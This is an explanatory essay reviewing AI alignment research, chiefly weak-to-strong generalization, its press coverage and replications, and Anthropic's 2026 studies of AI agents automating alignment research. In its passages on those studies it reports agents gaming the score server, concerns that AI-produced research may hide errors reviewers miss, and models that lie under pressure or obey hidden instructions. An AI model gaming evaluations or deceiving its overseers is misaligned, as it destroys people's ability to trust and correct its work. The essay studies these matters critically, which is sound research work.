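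This gain came from people correcting the AI, because they judged the sentences without seeing its verdicts. Showing them the search results and evidence the AI had found raised the combined score further, to 91.3 per cent, but this benefit disappeared as they gained practice. Showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence made them rely on it too much.

The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar rules with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, about four more correct answers out of 952, which is too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect rule could have raised accuracy much more. On the questions about detecting deception,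 the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

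## Weak-to-strong generalization

People could train a stronger model on their own flawed judgements instead of correcting its answers, and hope that it learns what they meant, even on questions they got wrong. This might work if the model already knows the right answers and only has to find out which task people want it to do. But the model might also learn to copy their mistakes.

In 2023, no model was far enough beyond human ability to test this directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. They worked with OpenAI's superalignment team, formed that July to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Collin Burns, the first author, had led the work on contrast-consistent search, an earlier attempt to extract knowledge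 from a model without reliable labels.

### A small model teaches a large one

The experiment began with pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained for a particular task. For each set of questions, the researchers trained a small model, the weak teacher, on half of the questions with the right answers. The weak teacher then answered the other half, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those answers, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the larger model on the right answers. Its score, the ceiling, estimates how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

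The main measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The weak-to-strong score measures the student's performance. The PGR is 0 if the student copies its teacher perfectly, 100 per cent if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

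Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80. The PGR is 10/20, or 50 per cent. Scores of 78, 79 and 80 also give a PGR of 50 per cent (1/2), but if the student's true score is one point higher or lower, the true PGR is 100 per cent or 0. With scores of 60, 70 and 80, the same error would only change the PGR to 55 or 45 per cent.

A score of 79 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so errors of one point are common. Some of this error cancels out when all three models answer the same questions. A PGR still means little unless the gap between teacher and ceiling is much larger than the error in the scores. Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across their language tasks, which limits the influence of a few tasks with tiny gaps.

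### Results on language, chess and chatbot preferences

The researchers took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense and converted them into questions with two possible answers for the language tasks. Students nearly always did better than their teachers. Even with very weak teachers, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

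The researchers then tried to make the students less inclined to copy. Ordinary training penalises a student for departing from its teacher's label. A "confidence loss" also penalises it for departing from its own best guess:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, teacher's label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own yes or no)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the target. The weight α rose to 0.75 early in training for the largest students. Suppose the teacher assigns yes a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.9. The student's prediction counts as a definite yes, or 1. With α at 0.75, training pulls the student towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student continues to favour yes. Without the extra term, training would pull it towards 0.3.

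With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing their methods, so the gain probably did not come just from choosing a method that happened to suit the test. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also treats a student's confident disagreement with the teacher the same way whether the student is right or wrong.

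In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40 per cent when the teacher was only a little weaker than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, it fell as the student got larger, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a model far more capable than people. The researchers got better results by working in several small steps, with each student teaching a slightly larger one. In preliminary tests, this helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with chatbot preferences.

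An appendix shows that chess students with much weaker teachers sometimes did worse than models of the same size that had no training on puzzles. PGR can hide this failure because its formula leaves out the student's performance before training. If the teacher scores 30, the large model scores 50 before training on the teacher's labels and 45 after, and the ceiling model scores 80, the PGR is 15/50, or 30 per cent, even though the training made the large model worse.

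The last task was reward modelling, which is part of how developers train chatbots. People say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent.

The researchers raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot responses, without data on which ones people had preferred. They reached 30 to 40 per cent only by also using the correct answers to choose the best point to stop training. They called this "cheating", since a real supervisor would not have those answers. The students' gains were generally smallest on reward modelling, the closest of the three tasks to real alignment work.

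### The researchers' own objections

Burns and colleagues listed several ways their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. One is that such a model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since it will have read so much human writing. It could learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, and larger students copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did.

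To see how much this could matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the teacher thought the proposed answer was correct. The average PGR fell from about 20 per cent on the original tasks to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80 to 4.6 per cent. This is an extreme test, because a supervisor's opinion would not normally appear in the question, but it shows that the students' success depended on their teachers' mistakes being hard for them to predict.

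Another experiment varied the kind of mistake in the labels for a set of science questions while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. When the mistakes were random, students were much more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the mistakes were easy to imitate, students barely improved on the labels. A student can therefore outperform its teacher partly by averaging out noise, which would not help with the systematic mistakes that people make.

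The researchers' second concern was "pretraining leakage". The large models had probably seen similar questions, with good human answers, in their training text. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues said that this difference "could cause our results to be overly optimistic".

The paper's own tests suggest that leakage could have had a large effect. On many of the seven language tasks tested, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples as after full training. A student model that needs so few examples may use the weak labels mainly to identify the task.

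The researchers partly addressed the problem with an image experiment. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, taught two students that had been pretrained on images without labels, and both outperformed it. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time. One student was right 64.2 per cent of the time, against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 41.5 per cent. The other was right only 60.7 per cent of the time but had a higher PGR, 57.8 per cent, because its ceiling was 63.7. However, people can still do this task and check the results.

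Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might generalize in ways that today's do not. Their plan for using the approach assumes that pretrained models will not already be deceptive, and that concepts such as honesty will be natural enough to a model for people to elicit them. It also assumes that a model can safely do alignment research before anyone has settled hard questions about human values. The researchers did not claim that these assumptions were necessarily true.

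The paper itself interprets its results cautiously. Burns and colleagues called them "highly encouraging", but described their methods as proofs of concept rather than solutions that anyone should deploy. They also thought ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

### What readers were told

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, made a bolder claim in its first paragraph, that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities". The experiment had shown this only for language questions with two possible answers, a restriction that the paper's abstract included. The students had recovered much less of GPT-4's ability to play chess and judge chatbot responses. The opening claim therefore overstated the result, and the company can't attribute this to a press office, because the announcement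 lists several of the researchers as its authors.

Further down, the announcement restricted the result to language tasks and changed "most" to "much". It also said that the confidence method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. As an example of how the experiment differed from the real problem, it said that future models might find human mistakes easier to imitate, but it did not mention pretraining leakage.

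Some journalists went further. Gizmodo ran the headline *Ilya Sutskever’s Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI*, a claim nobody at OpenAI had made, although the article noted that OpenAI did not consider the work a solution. The article also reported that training by smaller models had produced higher accuracy than "human training", but the larger models had done better than the smaller ones that trained them, and usually worse than models trained on the right answers. BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* called the first results promising.

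MIT Technology Review was more careful. In the passage quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue*, it wrote that the research heralded "no big breakthrough" and called the results mixed. But it also reported that GPT-4 taught by GPT-2 did 20 to 70 per cent better than GPT-2 on language tasks. If a teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, a student that did 70 per cent better would be right 102 per cent of the time. The figures were probably shares of the performance gap recovered, so a student that closed 70 per cent of a gap between 60 and 80 per cent would score 74 per cent.

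The same article, partly reposted in AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to*, quoted Pavel Izmailov, one of the researchers. He called it "a really surprising and positive result" that GPT-4 had outperformed its teacher at all. Thilo Hagendorff, an AI researcher at the University of Stuttgart, welcomed the experiment but pointed out that it did not address a superintelligence that hides its true behaviour and pretends to be aligned.

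Some readers on AI safety forums were more sceptical than the journalists. One thought that leakage explained much of the result, because the largest models did so well after a few examples. Another doubted that a superhuman research model could avoid hard philosophical questions, and wondered how anyone would know if its answers were correct. Burns and colleagues had raised both issues themselves, but only in the full paper.

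### Replication, and attempts to do better

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. It used 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. On four of these, all the models scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all 21 others. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

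The group had much less success when it tried to strengthen the effect. In one attempt, it relabeled the training questions with the student's answers, then trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also warned that, over many rounds, the student might settle on whatever pattern was most prominent to it, whether or not that pattern was related to the task. Contrast-consistent search had failed in a similar way when it identified "Banana" and "Shed" instead of the opinion in a film review.

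EleutherAI then used probes to find labels that might be wrong. Removing the labels that differed most from the probes' predictions gave worse results than ordinary weak-to-strong training, and so did replacing the teacher's labels with the probes' predictions.

The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it made no difference, it would win on at least 16 about 1.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that it helped, but the calculation ignores the size of the wins. EleutherAI's two tests, which took size into account, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the improvement was not statistically significant. The group had also tried several other changes, and one of them was likely to look best by luck. A reader who hopes the method works could cite the 16 wins accurately and still be too confident in it.

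These results don't contradict the large gain that Burns and colleagues reported, because they too found little benefit from the confidence loss with models of about this size. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already bring out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. That would explain why the other methods didn't help, but a poor choice of methods would explain it too. Where a student still falls short of its ceiling, training on the right answers has produced some ability that training on the weak labels did not.

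### Limits in theory and under changed conditions

In 2024 Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in their mathematical model of the problem, simply training the strong model on a weak teacher's labels has fundamental limits. They also proved that a refinement method, in which the strong model improves the teacher's answers before learning from them, can overcome those limits. But in 2025 they showed that refinement has an irreducible error and falls short of an ideal procedure that might be impractical to compute. Their proofs rest on simplifying assumptions, so the results don't establish how large the shortfall would be for a real language model.

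Training for too long can also undo the student's gains. In the 2023 experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues could identify that point only because they had the right answers. When they used the weak labels to choose it instead, they lost about 10 of those 15 points.

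*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a small image-processing network learning from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. With little data, the student could fit its teacher's mistakes and do either well or badly on new examples, depending on how much data it had. A developer who saw only that the student increasingly matched its labels could not tell which of these was happening.

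*Weak-to-strong generalization under distribution shifts* (2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the strong model less accurate than its weak teacher when the test data differed from the training data, which makes PGR negative. This matters for human supervisors because they would often have to judge work unlike anything they had learned to judge.

### A phenomenon or a method?

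Burns and colleagues used "weak-to-strong generalization" to name a phenomenon in which a student does better than the teacher that labelled its data. In their appendix on alignment plans, they also used the term for techniques, which they listed alongside debate-like methods as ways to align a model. Some later writers have treated weak-to-strong generalization as an alternative to scalable oversight. Others object that it is not an alignment technique. On one view, the experiment models the oversight problem, and researchers can use it to compare techniques.

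The objection is reasonable, because a technique has to specify who provides the labels, for which tasks, and how the model learns from them. The confidence loss, which is part of one technique, worked on language tasks with large students but not on chatbot preferences. Ordinary training on weak labels is another technique, but the researchers expected it to be inadequate for superhuman models. Observing weak-to-strong generalization is not evidence that either technique would work with human teachers.

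The confusion also affected how people understood the proposal. The small models in the experiment stood in for people, but Gizmodo told its readers that OpenAI needed to design small AI models to teach superhuman ones, and SiliconANGLE ran the headline *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). The analogy depends on people's mistakes resembling those of a small model, and someone who thinks the plan is to use small models as supervisors will overlook the question of whether they do.

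EleutherAI concluded that weak-to-strong generalization is not a complete solution to scalable oversight, because someone still has to verify that the model generalized as intended, and this requires a more reliable source of right answers than ordinary human supervision. The researchers had such a source in every experiment that produced a PGR figure.

Students have repeatedly outperformed their weak teachers, with private and open models and on images as well as text. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in 2026. These results don't show that a superhuman model trained on human judgements would do what people intended in the cases they had judged wrongly. Someone who expects such a model to copy people's mistakes could still predict a positive PGR in these experiments, because the teachers' mistakes were hard for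 the students to copy and the students had probably learned much of the material already. More results of the same kind would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question, however many datasets they covered. Tests with mistakes that the student can easily predict would be more informative. In the extreme version that Burns and colleagues tried, the student recovered almost none of the gap.

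## AI agents that nearly closed the weak-to-strong gap

The PGR of 0.97 comes from an Anthropic study of April 2026, in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The strong model was trained to pick the better of two chatbot responses. On this kind of task, the strong models in Burns and colleagues' study had usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

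Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to help decide which of the teacher's labels to trust.

The agents had some advantages in this comparison. They started with the researchers' code, worked for many more hours, and could invent methods while the people only tuned existing ones. The researchers also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the news post about the study, agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

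### How the test set became a validation set

The agents could not see the answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR as often as they liked. They used those scores to decide which methods to keep, change or abandon. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out test had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

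Suppose 20 runs of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one should be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a true PGR of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best run should score about 0.59 on average, but only 0.50 on a fresh test.

This can happen even when nobody hopes for the method to work. A program that ran the method 20 times and printed the highest score would inflate the result as much as an eager researcher would.

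Luck of this kind probably explains only a small part of the agents' gain. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 would be about 15 standard deviations, far more than picking the best of thousands of equally good runs could produce. But selection also favours methods that suit the particular models and data. Their advantage will show up again if someone repeats the experiment with the same models and data, but it may disappear with a different model or task.

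The scores also gave the agents indirect access to the right answers. Burns and colleagues had called it "cheating" to use those answers even to decide when to stop training, and the agents used them, through the scores, to choose entire methods. That is a reasonable way to discover a method, but the method then has to work on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Some agents also gamed the score in other ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected.

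Selection can hide mistakes as well as inflate scores. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if developers train AI systems to produce research that humans approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the systems weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

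Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to two new tasks: judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and judging whether computer code was correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings but not to add or remove components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before any training, and these were much poorer for code.

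The score of 0.94 is good evidence that the best method's result on the chat data was not just luck. Even 0.47 was about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. However, a method that works with one pair of small models may still fail with larger models.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about how helpful chatbot responses were. Their best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Because they picked the best of several configurations, even that gain may be an overestimate.

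Anthropic wrote in the news post that the method used in the failed trial was the agents' most effective. In the research post, Wen and colleagues instead call it one of the top performers and report that it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below another method's 0.93. The failed trial is therefore not direct evidence about the best method.

Wen and colleagues tried a method that asks the strong model, in several ways, to choose between two responses. The method uses the answers to estimate where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, corrects those labels, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token and had not tried letting it reason first.

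This explanation is plausible, and it fits the other method's earlier failure on code, which also happened because the strong model's initial judgements were poor. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. Until someone tests it, the trial is evidence against the method they used, though it cannot show that the other methods would fail too. Wen and colleagues also concluded more broadly that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the models and data they are working with.

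### The headline and the failed transfer

In the research post's summary, Wen and colleagues wrote that the agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating "this kind of research" was already practical. They reported the Sonnet 4 result only later in the post. The first claim is accurate for this task if "human researchers" means two people tuning existing methods for a week. In the news post, Anthropic reported the failed transfer and said the study was not a sign that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists. Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

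Anthropic's larger hope was to use weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains to train AI agents to judge vaguer questions, which have no score. The methods would have to transfer for this to work, so the trial on Sonnet 4 is more relevant than the 0.97 result.

Press coverage erred in both directions. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reported the PGR as a "97% success rate" and described Claude as roughly four times as effective as human researchers. PGR is the fraction of the performance gap recovered, so it measures neither success rate nor relative effectiveness. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy, PGRs of 0.23 and 0.97 would mean accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent.

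The Decoder put the failed transfer in its headline, which gave readers a better idea of what the study had found. But it repeated Anthropic's mistake about which method had failed, and so reported that the winning method's results had "vanished in production". The research post shows that the researchers had tried a different method in production.

Some people at Anthropic drew wider conclusions. In issue 454 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark, a co-founder of the company, reported the failure and called the study a very early sign that AI research could be automated. He went on to write about an expanding "machine economy", though the study covered only one task with an answer key. In a later essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic repeated the 97 per cent figure and said the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models. That wording suggests a partial success, but the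 researchers could not distinguish any gain at that scale from noise.

### The August follow-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different job. The agents had to train small models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to stop misbehaving in ten ways, such as lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and typically tried more than 150 methods.

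This time the agents worked on several datasets at once, as the researchers had recommended in April. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 64 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 8 per cent on a third, its geometric mean is 32 per cent (the cube root of 64 × 64 × 8), while its ordinary average is about 45 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap on the problem of giving in to users' mistaken beliefs to 96 per cent on the problem of exploiting flaws in a stated goal.

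Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When agents worked on only one benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on it and nearly as much on one benchmark they had not seen. But it closed only 2 per cent on another and did worse than the untrained model on a fourth.

Chen and colleagues also separated selection from testing. For each problem they hid one benchmark from the agents, then used it to choose among the leading methods, which they recognised made it a validation set. Their final test was a behavioural audit using Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios, converses with the model being tested and rates its worst behaviour. They had not used the audit to choose any of these methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on nearly every problem and length of conversation. The methods also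 worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, both on the hidden benchmarks and in the audit.

This removes much of the worry about selection, although the audit suggests that the agents' rankings became less informative near the top. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For hidden instructions, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The researchers audited only four methods for each problem, so they could not tell whether further gains had stopped or were too small to detect. A score of 5.7 means that the model still deceived people fairly often or fairly badly.

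Selection also affects Anthropic's comparison of the agents with human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reported in its summary that the agents had closed 85 per cent of the gap and six experienced researchers 20 per cent. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages the researchers' individual proposals. The best of about 150 attempts will usually beat an average proposal even if the agents' ideas are no better than the researchers'. The researchers also could not see a score and try again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score is "biased upwards" and do not treat the comparison as direct.

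The summary also overstated how well the models kept their other abilities. Anthropic wrote that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Each method passed the capability check because its fall was within the margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for all ten falls. Even if runs that used the same model are counted as one, leaving five independent results, all five would fall by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the researchers left "reliably" out of the title and wrote that the methods "largely" preserved capability, which is closer to their results.

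Selection can also favor methods that barely stay within such limits. In week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the researchers rejected any method that made a model refuse noticeably more harmless requests. Most rejected methods failed this check, including many with higher safety scores than the winners. Both winners barely passed, so a small measurement error could have changed the result.

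None of this repeats the test that failed in April, because the models used to check whether methods transferred had at most 14 billion parameters and did not go through Anthropic's production training. The researchers came closest with an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

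This is encouraging because methods may not need to transfer if agents can search for them directly on the model that needs fixing. But the agent was trying to improve its score on a Petri audit, and the 65 per cent is the highest score on that same audit. The experiment therefore lacked the independent test the researchers had used for the small models. Anthropic also called the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure because it needed only about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues caution that they addressed and measured only ten kinds of failure, so the two procedures were not doing the same job.

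The follow-up therefore fixes the April study's main problem with selection, at least for small models, but does not show whether methods found on small models work in production. Researchers could test this by applying a method that agents chose on small models, unchanged, to a production model and measuring the result with an audit that was not used during the search.

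## What the cases share and whether hope explains them

Most of the AI results that later disappointed people were sound measurements. Anthropic's agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data, for example, but that score could not show that their methods would work in production. The table compares this case with seven others.

| Case | What people hoped for | What researchers measured | Strongest claim, and who made it | Test that mattered | Standing in 2026 |
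|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Seeing what a classifier relies on | How convincing the picture looked | A clear map explains the answer (implied by researchers who chose maps by appearance) | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | The test is routine, but results depend on the images and scoring |
| Contrast-consistent search | Extracting a model's knowledge without having the answers | Accuracy on questions with known answers | It extracts a model's latent knowledge (later papers) | Irrelevant words and opinions in the prompt (Farquhar and colleagues) | Still in use, but may track another prominent feature |
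| Causal tracing | Finding where a model stores a fact | Success of edits at that place | An accurate understanding of where and how models store facts (Meng and colleagues) | Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact (Hase and colleagues) | Edits work, but tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a single fact |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of a model's concepts | Readable features and accurate reconstruction | The next obstacle is engineering, not science (Anthropic) | Linear probes (Smith and colleagues) and restricted SAEs (Korznikov and colleagues) | Useful for exploration, but not shown to find a model's true concepts |
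| Debate | Honest answers from systems that know more than the judge | The judge's accuracy | Aligned behaviour far beyond the judge's abilities, stated as a hope (OpenAI) | Judges who could see everything (Elasky and Nakasako) | Helps some capable judges, and has improved training on mathematics |
| AI assistants | People supervising a more capable model | The joint score of person and model | Conversation is a surprisingly effective oversight strategy (Bowman and colleagues) | Whether people correct the model's errors (Recchia and colleagues) | The gain is real, but how much came from oversight is unknown |
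| Weak-to-strong generalization | A strong model learning what weaker supervisors meant | PGR | A GPT-2-level model can elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities (OpenAI) | Teachers' mistakes that students could easily copy (Burns and colleagues) | The effect replicates, but not yet with people supervising a superhuman model |
| AI agents doing alignment research | Methods that also work on production models | PGR on small models | Agents outperform human researchers (Anthropic) | A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 (Wen and colleagues) | Later methods work on small models, but production use is unproven |

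In most of these cases, the measure could rise even when the hoped-for property was absent. A saliency map can outline a bird just because the photograph contains edges, and a person and a model can score higher together even if the person never catches an error. The most informative tests usually removed the supposed cause and checked whether the measure stayed high.

Debate is a partial exception, because a judge's accuracy is close to what people want from debate. It is unclear whether results from judges who lack access to a text, or from critics who have no reason to lie, apply to harder cases.

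Most of the original effects held up, but later tests weakened either the explanation of the effect or the expectation that it would carry over elsewhere.

The cases differ more in who overread the result. Meng and colleagues overread theirs in their own paper, whereas later writers dropped many of the cautions about contrast-consistent search. With SAEs and weak-to-strong generalization, company announcements made stronger claims than the papers. Anthropic's researchers continued to discuss the unsolved problems. Two months after the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) included a post by the researcher Chris Olah called "The Next Five Hurdles".

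Corrections also took different lengths of time. Critical tests of contrast-consistent search and causal tracing appeared within about a year. SAEs became prominent in 2023, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al.) thoroughly compared them with simpler methods in early 2025. Nearly three years passed before Recchia and colleagues questioned the gain from AI assistants. The papers on weak-to-strong generalization and the agents themselves contained the most damaging evidence, so readers could have corrected their first impression the same day.

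### Other explanations

Hope would produce errors of this kind, but so would several other things.

One possible explanation is money. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced language models. At least one author was affiliated with a company in 27.65 per cent of the papers, and in 2024 the share was above a third. They did not test whether those papers reached more favourable conclusions. In nutrition research, according to a study they cite, papers funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

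Financial interest could explain why the boldest claims about SAEs and weak-to-strong generalization appeared in company announcements. It explains the claims about causal tracing less well, since university researchers led that work. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic published its failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, or why Google DeepMind published results that undermined its investment in SAEs.

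*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) reports a survey of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. The median author gave a paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance. The conference accepted 25.8 per cent, and authors had been reminded that the rate in recent years was about 21 per cent. Among papers given more than a 35 per cent chance, those with higher forecasts were not accepted more often. AI researchers can evidently be very overconfident about their own work, but the survey can't separate the effect of wanting acceptance from the effects of having a career interest in it and, presumably, thinking the papers were good.

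Selective publication can mislead readers even if every researcher is impartial. Suppose 20 groups test useless methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of a good-looking result. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group gets such a result, and journals and reporters may ignore the other groups. This could explain why people hear more about successes, but not why someone draws too strong a conclusion from a given result.

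Researchers also choose their fields. Someone who thought SAEs were a dead end in 2023 would probably have worked on something else, so the people studying SAEs would have been unusually confident in them even if no one's judgment had been swayed by what they wanted. If one researcher starts out 80 per cent confident in a method and another 20 per cent, and both correctly give a favourable result a likelihood ratio of 3, they finish at 92 and 43 per cent. Confident people can therefore reasonably stay confident, and their disagreement with sceptics isn't evidence that either side is biased.

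In the online question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider to the field expected the negative findings about SAEs to be overblown, because about half of the research in the area used SAEs and it seemed unlikely that so many talented people had been mistaken. Such a prior can lead someone to discount bad news even without wanting SAEs to work. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because many of those people may have chosen SAEs after reading the same few papers, in which case their choices are not independent evidence.

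Immature measures are another possible cause. They are a good explanation for the SAE case, where researchers had no right answers to check against, and for weak-to-strong generalization. But they don't explain why researchers left out comparisons that were already available, such as testing a linear probe or calculating how well people would score by deferring to the model.

Finally, hindsight makes the missing comparisons look more obvious than they were. It also affects which cases people remember, because a method that passed every later control makes a less interesting story. A collection of famous disappointments is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers read too much into their results.

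### Separating wishes from beliefs

The most useful evidence would be ratings of the same result by readers who have the same knowledge and prior beliefs but differ in whether they want the method to work. If those who wanted it to work gave higher ratings, neither their knowledge nor their prior beliefs could explain the difference.

Comparing AI optimists with AI pessimists would not isolate the effect of hope, because the two camps differ in what they know as well as in what they might want. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a successful test has to manipulate the desire itself. In AI research, an experimenter could randomly assign people to work on one of two methods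 for a month, then have everyone judge the same new results for both. A month's work might also teach people about their own method, so the experimenter would have to measure their beliefs just before showing them the results.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to test people who already hold different beliefs. Suppose a researcher thinks her method's true score on a new test is equally likely to be above or below 70 per cent. She then gets a message saying that the score is higher or lower than that, and has to judge whether the message is true. By her own estimate, a true message would say "higher" half the time, and so would a false one, which gives the opposite answer. The likelihood ratio is 1, so neither message should affect her trust in its source. If she trusts "higher" more than "lower", her prior can't explain the difference.

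Thaler used this design to find politically motivated reasoning on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change. The design depends on people stating their real median. For example, a researcher who modestly said 70 but expected 80 would have good reason to believe "higher".

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) use the order of information instead. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information should not affect their final belief. An experimenter could tell half of a group of reviewers that a study favours their own method before they read how it was done, and tell the other half afterwards. If the two halves reached different final judgements, their priors alone would not explain the difference, although ordinary limits of memory and attention might.

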